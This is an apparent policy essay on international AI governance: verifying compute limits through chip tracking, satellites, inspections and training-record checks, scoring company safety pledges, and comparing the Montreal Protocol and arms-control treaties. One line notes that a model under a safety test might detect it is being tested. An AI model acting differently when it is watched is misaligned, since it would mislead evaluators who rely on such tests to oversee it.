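Most opponents of a treaty still want some safeguards. Thierer favours constant communication between countries, "soft law" (informal norms and agreements that courts cannot enforce) and cooperation among small groups of states. Others prefer liability, national rules or technical standards. All of these can reduce the risk, but they differ in how they deal with a danger from abroad.

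#### Liability law

Making developers pay for the harm they cause gives them a reason to be careful without requiring officials to know which precautions are best. Nobody could sue after an extinction, so the American legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. For example, an AI agent might cause $1 million of damage in a break-in, and a court might find that the developer had taken a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. That risk equals one expected death, so a court that valued a life at $10 million would add $10 million to the award.

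The court would have to estimate that one-in-a-million chance, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, so large awards for near misses would probably need new legislation.

Liability works best across borders when a treaty supports it. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, partly under a 1972 convention that makes states liable for damage by their space objects. The Soviet Union paid 3 million. Without a similar convention on AI, an Australian harmed by a Chinese model would have to win in court and then find a way to collect the money. Opponents of a treaty prefer liability, but it would need a binding international rule to work against foreign developers.

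#### National rules

A government can inspect developers on its own territory and force them to stop, which no international body can do today. It can also influence foreign companies that want to sell there, as the EU does, but it has little influence over a foreign company that keeps a dangerous model for its own use.

By restricting chip sales, the United States can slow Chinese developers without China's consent, although it allows some sales under licence. These export controls don't make American developers any safer, and they give China a reason to regard American talk of safety as an excuse for the restrictions. In 2024 Fu Cong warned that planned American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI could split the world's standards and rules.

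#### Technical standards

Standards cross borders more easily than laws because companies adopt them to win customers. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and auditors in any country can certify a company under it. A standard can also gain some legal force, because World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base their technical regulations on existing international standards.

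However, ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's management procedures, so an auditor could certify a company whose models are dangerous. A standard for the models themselves would need an agreed test of whether a frontier model is safe, and no such test exists. A company that expects to win the race can also ignore a voluntary standard when it matters most.

#### Agreements among a few states

A small group of countries can agree faster than 193. The Trump administration prefers to work with "like-minded" nations, as Lovelace told the General Assembly, and Amodei's plan also starts with democracies. Such a group could share test results, recognise one another's evaluations and adopt common thresholds. It would reduce the race between American companies but not the race with China, which is the reason most often given for not slowing down.

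The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy shows how little a small agreement may cover. It is legally binding, and the EU ratified it in May 2026, but the United States has signed but not ratified it, and China is not a party. OhmyNews notes that the convention doesn't provide for monitoring AI research and development.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all the leading developers. If Scher and colleagues are right that a company elsewhere would need a couple of years to catch up, a pause by these two countries could provide the time Amodei wants for safety research without a global treaty. A longer pause would have to include the other countries that can make or buy advanced chips, and those countries would want a say in the rules.

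## Whether compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

If the United States and China agreed to pause, each would keep its promise only while it believed that the other was doing the same. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the party that has to show its compliance the prover, and the party that checks it the verifier. The verifier has to establish four things:

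1. The prover's reports of what it trained and ran are accurate.
2. The reported work complies with the rules, for example because a model passed the required safety tests.
3. The data centres that the prover declared did no large jobs that it left out.
4. The prover has no large data centres, or scattered collections of chips, that it didn't declare.

A country that wants to cheat has to defeat the verifier on only one of these, and will choose the easiest. Perfect records from every declared data centre are therefore of little use if the country also has a hidden one.

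Most proposals start with chips because the other inputs to AI are harder to monitor. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, and electricity has many other uses.

### How many chips a violation needs

Suppose an agreement forbids a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run would take 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds. To finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a developer would need about 160,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips would draw about 225 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

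A run of 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, needs only about 320 chips and 0.45 megawatts of power. The chips would fit in three or four shipping containers. Almost every part of verification is harder for a run this small than for a larger one.

### Chip registries and supply-chain records

A registry would record the owner and location of every AI chip from the factory onwards. It could reveal that chips had gone missing before anyone built a secret data centre with them.

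The AI chip industry is unusually easy to monitor because few companies can make the parts and equipment. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could already track all new AI chips by monitoring these companies, and could halt production if tracking failed.

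Someone breaking the agreement could smuggle chips in transit or use ones sold before the registry began. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain untraced. A million chips could carry out six of the larger runs at once, although the untraced ones probably belong to many different owners. Their number is likely to grow each year without a registry.

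### Satellite images and electricity records

Satellites can look for data centres without the other country's consent. The most useful clue is the cooling equipment, which Koopmanschap and Barten compare for facilities of different sizes:

| Number of Nvidia H100 chips, or equivalent | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
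| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, a computer program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records can reveal a large load that hardly varies between day and night. But a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill has a similar load, and the verifier needs the local utility's help to see the records.

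A state could bury a data centre, disguise it as a factory, or split the work among several sites. If it divided the 160,000 chips among 32 sites, each would have 5,000 chips and draw 7 megawatts, which is too small for satellites to find reliably. Training across distant sites is harder, but the methods are improving. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state is trying to conceal its facilities, nobody can rule out a hidden one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

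### On-site inspection

Inspectors could start work as soon as governments let them in. They could count the chips in a data centre, check serial numbers and install cameras to show whether anyone removes chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes such visits as established but invasive. Inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about, so an agreement would also need to let them inspect suspicious buildings at short notice.

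The obvious model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose methods Krawec (2026) examines in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. A state gives the agency an itemised list of the nuclear material at each facility, including its type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors compare this list with their own measurements. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of material, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find only 510 kg, the missing 10 kg has to be explained. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. It also checks each state's account against news reports, scientific papers, trade data and information from other governments.

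Inspectors could count AI chips much as they account for nuclear material, but the count wouldn't show what the chips had been used for. Enriching uranium to weapons grade leaves particles that an inspector can pick up by wiping a surface with a cloth, whereas a chip used in an illegal training run looks the same as one used to forecast the weather. Theft would also be harder to detect, because a thief can copy a model without removing the original, while stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts. The computing needed for a given AI ability has also been falling by two thirds every year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

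Krawec thinks compulsory lists of data-centre hardware are unlikely in the near term, because no international body has the power to demand them. She is more optimistic about a public database of news, patents, shipping records and model announcements, which independent researchers could build without anyone's permission. It would help inspectors decide where to look, but a government could keep its most secret work out of it.

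### Training records that inspectors can re-check

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to learn what chips had been doing. Much of the later research builds on his design, which works roughly as follows:

1. At random moments, each chip records a digital fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
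3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of owners and read their fingerprints. The developer must produce the training record that explains each one.
4. Inspectors repeat a few short segments of the training and check that they get approximately the same result. They can't expect an exact match, because tiny hardware differences build up.

If the record of a training run is genuine, it shows how much computing the run used and what data went into it. Inspectors can also test the finished model.

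Checking only a sample of chips makes inspection affordable for large runs. Suppose a fraction q of all chips took part in an illegal run, and each of those chips has a probability u of having saved an incriminating fingerprint. If inspectors check s chips, their chance of finding at least one fingerprint is 1 − (1 − qu)^s. In Shavit's example, a chip saves a fingerprint about once every ten days, so u is 95% over a month.

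The run with 160,000 chips would use about 0.8% of the world's 20.2 million. Checking about 300 random chips a month would give inspectors a 90% chance of catching it. To have the same chance of catching the run with 320 chips, they would have to check about 150,000 a month.

Shavit estimated that detecting training runs of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. By the same formula, enforcing MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations would take about 2,300 inspectors.

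The method doesn't work yet, because a developer might forge a training record that leads to the right fingerprint. Researchers have already fooled early versions of the re-running test, and a government might be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training. Shavit suggested making developers commit to their data and settings before a run starts, and keeping some of the inspectors' tests secret. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting fake code and data as an open problem.

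Inspectors would also have to account for the time when chips were supposedly idle or doing something else. Over 90 days, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours. If its owner can document 95% of them, the remaining 5% could conceal about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, which is over MIRI's limit.

### Features built into chips

Manufacturers could build some checks into the chips themselves. With a feature called secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which could sign a certificate for every job. A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering signals from trusted servers. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes at most 4 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 600 km from the server. More ambitiously, manufacturers could make chips that stop working unless the verifier keeps renewing their licence.

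Checks that rely on chips are hard to secure because a cheating state would own the chips and could attack them in private. If it extracted the secret key that a chip uses to sign its answers, another device could answer in the chip's place. Such security features have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module in 2020 using a laptop, and 55 weaknesses found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

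Separate devices avoid some of this expense. Engineers could attach power meters to existing chips, or devices that record the data passing between the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. The verifier would still have to infer what the chips were doing from external measurements. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around both the built-in features and the attached devices until researchers make substantial progress.

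### Interviews and whistleblowers

People could start reporting violations without any new hardware. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, compared with 18% for a group of 20.

A government planning to cheat would choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, so the real chances could be much lower. AI could also replace some of the people who might otherwise talk. An agreement could help by giving inspectors regular private meetings with staff and by protecting staff who speak to them. California's law wouldn't protect those staff if the inspectors were foreign officials.

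Interviews could uncover violations even when people try to hide them, because a group may struggle to keep its lies consistent. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Spying doesn't require the other state's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government that accuses a rival on the basis of secret intelligence may find it hard to convince others.

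### How better algorithms erode a compute limit

All of these methods have more trouble with small projects, and dangerous projects may become small. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the ability that a developer gets from 5 × 10^26 operations now will cost much less later:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 | 225 MW |
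| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 54,000 | 75 MW |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 18,000 | 25 MW |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6,000 | 8 MW |
| 5 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 660 | 0.9 MW |

By the third year, the data centre would be too small for satellites to find reliably. The table does not account for faster chips, which would further reduce the number needed. However, algorithms might improve more slowly than they have so far.

A rule with a fixed limit would eventually stop covering this ability. California's threshold of 10^26 operations would no longer cover it after about a year and a half, the EU's 10^25 after three and a half years, and MIRI's 10^24 after less than six. Andrea Miotti's June essay set no figure, but Miotti had co-written a 2025 plan that, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, would ban runs above 10^27 operations and require licences from 10^25. Under that plan, an ability that takes 10^27 operations today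 would need no licence in a little over four years, unless regulators lowered the threshold.

Lowering the threshold each year would cover more universities and small companies, and so create more places to hide violations. This is one reason to restrict research on algorithms as well, as MIRI proposes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers ways to check compliance with such restrictions, such as automatically scanning requests to AI models for signs of forbidden research. These checks work only on monitored chips, so researchers could still develop better algorithms in a small secret data centre.

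Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't keep a particular ability out of reach forever, but they think it could let governments see the newest abilities first and prepare defences before those abilities spread. This could work well against cyberattacks, because defenders can repair the weaknesses that a new model finds. It is much less reassuring to someone who thinks nobody could defend against a superintelligence.

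### Checking a model without reading it

Verification also has to protect secrets. A government won't let a rival read the weights of its best model, partly because the rival could then use the model. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board wants ways to confirm how models are trained and tested without undermining confidentiality, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*.

Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of computers with no connection to the outside world that both sides have reason to trust. The developer first gives inspectors digital fingerprints of its training records. It later loads the records themselves into the cluster, which checks that they match the fingerprints, runs the agreed tests and reports only whether each one passed. Each yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information, so a thousand tests would reveal at most 1,000 bits, while a model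 with a trillion parameters might take up 8 trillion bits.

The hard part is building a computer that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and guard the machines while the prover controls everything that leaves the building. A rival could also design the devices attached to a prover's own chips to spy or to sabotage the data centre. To prevent this, both sides could agree on a simple public design and take apart a random sample of the devices to check that they contain nothing extra.

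Britain's AI Security Institute has already piloted one part of checking compliance, confidential safety tests, with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But the verifier must also know that the model it tests is the one in use, that the tests measure the right thing, and that the model hasn't detected that it is being tested.

Secrecy will probably be the biggest obstacle to checking compliance with rules on military AI. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) expect that even after five years of serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent.

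### What research could fix, and how soon

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about data centres. They conclude that states can't verify detailed rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort, even assuming that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can train models across many small sites.

Scher and Thiergart also think that most methods need years of research. They are most optimistic about a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and monitors it. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues give no date, but want pilot projects and then attacks by expert hackers before mass production. Research on these processors received only $4.1 million in grants in 2024, about the price of 137 H100 chips.

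Koopmanschap and Barten don't know whether research could produce better methods for finding small hidden clusters, or whether the clusters are too much like ordinary buildings. If the other tools take five years, the ability in the table will need only 660 chips by then. The tools could still monitor the largest new runs, but they would probably come too late to contain that ability unless governments had tracked the chips in the meantime.

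A pause of a year or two would be much easier to check. After two years, the same ability would still take 18,000 chips and 25 megawatts of power. Satellites could probably find a site that large, unless the violator split the chips among several sites. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres, and interviewers could talk to staff.

Companies could keep serving customers during the pause. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips and restricting the connections between groups, so that the data centre could still run models for users but the groups could not be combined to train a large one. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. A single group would need about seven and a half months to reach even MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations.

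## Whether pledges and treaties change conduct

When inspectors find that a company or government has broken a promise, the finding achieves little unless someone then behaves differently. AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, and researchers have scored several sets of them. Treaties on weapons and pollution have a much longer record.

### The White House commitments of 2023

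Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House, most of them in 2023. The commitments included testing models, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

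The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which signed only in July 2024, came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven scored zero. They did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, partly because companies that make no such models got the points automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

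A company that scored zero may have acted on a commitment without reporting it. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. High scores are also hard to interpret. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, but a company that wants customers would do this anyway. To show that the pledge changed anything, researchers would need to know how the companies would have behaved without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish this kind of information.

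### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies first made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more ambitious. Twenty companies promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risk below the thresholds.

According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had not published a framework, including the Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and 01.ai. This is a poor result, because publishing a document is about the easiest promise on the list to keep and the easiest for outsiders to check.

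*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so they could keep their pledges without taking those steps.

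These scores measure what companies wrote, and it is often unclear whether the companies follow it, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic (2026) still lists these lapses on its policy page and says they posed minimal risk. That may well be true, but outsiders learned of the lapses only because the company reported them.

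### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded companies' practices as well as their documents. A panel of seven experts, including Yi Zeng and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The grades run from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0):

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for existential safety |
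|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Another panel might have graded differently, because each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential. It also organised the pause letter, so strict grading is unsurprising.

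The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. This finding depends much less on the grading, because anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

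Mistral came last although it is based in the EU, which has some of the strictest AI laws. Its ranking is weak evidence about whether those laws work, because the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August, two months after the panel's evidence ended.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the model for many other frameworks. It committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

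Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues mainly that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This makes the argument that someone else will build the technology anyway part of company policy. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

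In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards Anthropic had planned for later models might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

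Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, from the second version of the policy onwards, a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but he conceded that people could easily have thought it was binding. One critic who replied recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said it was binding.

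For models that could greatly speed up the work of top research teams, the new policy still promises a delay in two cases. Anthropic will wait for a strong safety argument if it has a significant lead, or if all its close competitors can make such an argument for their own models. The promise does not cover a close race with at least one rival that cannot make such an argument, which is the case that worries people most. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it may also pause in other cases, and in the July version it states that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Nobody outside the company can count on such a pause, though its six-week training delay in November suggests that it will sometimes choose one.

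Anthropic says the promise changed its conduct for a while. To comply, the company built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it switched on stricter safeguards at what it calls a reasonable cost. It has kept those safeguards, but it dropped a part of the promise that would have been far more expensive and that it had not yet had to carry out.

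The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A law with capability thresholds would give developers the same reason if they did their own testing. Williams and Freund think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

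### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, and no court can enforce it. The single page asks each company for four layers of control:

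1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure the controls work, and fixes them if they don't.
3. An external auditor checks the company from outside.
4. A committee of the board oversees the company's compliance.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force, but the Accord was still voluntary in early December.

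On 3 December, US officials met the companies that had signed the AI accord to discuss how to carry it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards in place, and it "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

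After two months, the White House had a timetable to announce but no audits. The timetable is still an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring, because a journalist can ask each company in January who its auditor is. The value of the audits is much less certain. A company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and the Accord has no penalty for a company that fails or ignores an audit. No Chinese developer has signed, so the Accord also does nothing about the race with China.

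### What happens after countries sign treaties

A treaty is legally binding, but that doesn't guarantee it works either. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, made the broadest attempt to find out whether treaties work. They searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. They combined the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis.

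Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only treaty design choice that seemed likely to help, and Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, advise governments to use them more.

An AI treaty would probably count as a security treaty, so this finding is discouraging. But studies of this kind have several weaknesses, some of which are worst for the treaties most similar to one on AI.

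Countries choose which treaties to join, which makes a treaty's effect hard to measure. A useless treaty can look effective if well-behaved countries join first, and a useful one can look harmful if countries with the worst problems join to get help. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but not for a government's private intentions.

Joining a treaty can also change how a government measures the problem. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* cites the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the analysis linked to a rise in child labour. The rise may be real, but governments may also count working children more carefully after joining.

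When nearly every country has joined a treaty, there are few non-members to compare with members. Non-members may also benefit from the treaty. For example, when refrigerator makers stopped using gases that damage the ozone layer, they changed the products they sold everywhere.

Treaties against rare disasters are the hardest to judge. Suppose a treaty halves the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of 50 years without nuclear war would be about 61% without the treaty and 78% with it. Fifty years without nuclear war would be only about 1.3 times as likely with the treaty, so they would be very weak evidence that it worked, even though it might have saved hundreds of millions of lives.

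The finding on enforcement has a similar problem, because governments accept penalties most readily when they already intend to comply. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that many treaties have good compliance records because they require little more than states would have done anyway. The synthesis gives good reason to doubt that signatures alone would restrain AI developers, but it can't show how much difference penalties would make.

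### Four treaties compared

The details of individual treaties help to explain why some worked better than others. The table asks the same questions about four of them:

| | Could others see cheating? | Were there substitutes? | Were there penalties? | Who stayed out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Yes, if it was large, by sampling the air | Yes, for most uses | Loss of trade and funding | Eventually nobody |
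| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Sometimes, through inspections and spying | Partly: protection by allies, and civilian nuclear power | UN sanctions, if the Security Council agreed | India, Israel and Pakistan; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Rarely, because it has no inspectors | Yes, other weapons | None without the Security Council | A few states, including Israel |
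| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Usually after an attack, less often before | Yes, other weapons | Loss of voting rights, and sanctions if states agreed | Egypt and North Korea; Israel signed but hasn't ratified |

#### The Montreal Protocol

Countries have phased out about 98% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol covers. Members may not trade these substances with non-members, so a country that stayed out would have lost suppliers and customers. A fund pays poorer countries to switch to substitutes, and China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund.

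Countries had agreed to stop making the gas CFC-11 by 2010, but some producers broke the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the gas had risen by about a quarter since 2012. A year later another team used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities raided factories, and emissions soon fell again.

#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

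President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit their spread, but the United States also protected allies such as Japan and West Germany, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes.

Inspections failed in Iraq, which ran a secret nuclear programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. The inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In North Korea, inspectors found discrepancies in the plutonium accounts in 1992, but the country tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its weapons despite years of sanctions. Detection and penalties did not stop a government that was willing to accept almost any hardship.

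#### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak, but the Convention gave it no right to inspect the site, and the Soviet Union could veto any action by the Security Council.

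Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Despite its size, it had stayed largely hidden for about 16 years because the state controlled who could travel and punished anyone who talked, which is a reason to be wary of relying on whistleblowers. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the programme who defected later, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections neither side could reassure the other.

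#### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. By 2023 they had confirmed that member states had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was less effective against weapons that members did not declare. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. Russia vetoed an extension of the joint OPCW-UN investigation, and members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. The Convention allows any member to demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none ever has.

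### Which of these treaties AI resembles

Frontier training now needs scarce equipment at large sites that inspectors can visit, as the production of nuclear material does. If algorithms keep improving, it will become more like biological weapons research, because a small team could do dangerous work in an ordinary-looking building. Air samples exposed the CFC-11 factories, but a training run releases nothing that another country could measure from a distance.

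Companies that made ozone-depleting gases could sell other gases instead. DuPont, the largest of them, came to support limits when it expected to have substitutes ready. During a halt in development, an AI company could sell its existing models, or models built only for medicine. These would be good enough for many customers, but not for a government that expects superintelligence to determine which country is militarily dominant. For a similar reason, the five recognised nuclear powers have kept their nuclear arsenals, whereas many generals thought chemical and biological weapons unreliable and saw little loss in giving them up.

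Members of an AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade rule by refusing to sell advanced chips to countries that stay out, as in MIRI's draft agreement. This would put pressure on most of the world but much less on the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, or on China, which is building its own chip industry. Both countries can also veto action by the Security Council, as the Soviet Union could when it broke the Biological Weapons Convention.

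The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for inspecting private companies. OPCW inspectors have made thousands of visits to commercial chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets. The chemical industry helped to negotiate those rules, and AI developers would probably be more willing to accept inspectors if they helped to negotiate the rules for their own industry.

Four cases can't show which of these features matters most. Under the Montreal Protocol, cheating could be detected, substitutes were available, there were penalties, and every country eventually joined, so it's impossible to tell how the treaty would have done without any one of these. Some of its advantages also resulted from its success, since companies developed substitutes faster once they knew the old gases would be illegal. The four treaties are also among the most famous, and a different selection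 might suggest other lessons.

The standard of success would also be stricter for AI. Only four countries outside the five recognised powers have nuclear weapons, about 2% of the world's states, and many people reasonably consider that a success. A treaty against uncontrollable superintelligence would fail completely if even one country built it. The CFC-11 factories operated for several years before anyone traced them, but the ozone layer could recover from the damage. A treaty on superintelligence might have to stop its first serious violation within months, which none of these four treaties has had to do.

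## How a global body on AI safety could be organised

No international body can inspect an AI developer today, let alone order it to stop training a model. A body with those powers wouldn't have to start from nothing, because other organisations already do some of its work:

| Function | Who does some of it in December 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | The UN's scientific panel on AI | It can't demand developers' data |
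| Setting standards | ISO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the EU | Only the EU's rules are binding, and only for its own market |
| Evaluating models | National AI safety institutes | Most need the developer's consent |
| Sharing incident reports | Some national and state authorities | Few reports have to reach other countries |
| Verifying compliance | Nobody internationally | States have agreed no limits to verify |
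| Enforcing rules | National governments and the EU | They can't stop a developer abroad |
| Sharing benefits | A UN network of centres, and a new organisation led by China | The UN's proposed fund has no named donors |

### The UN's panel and dialogue

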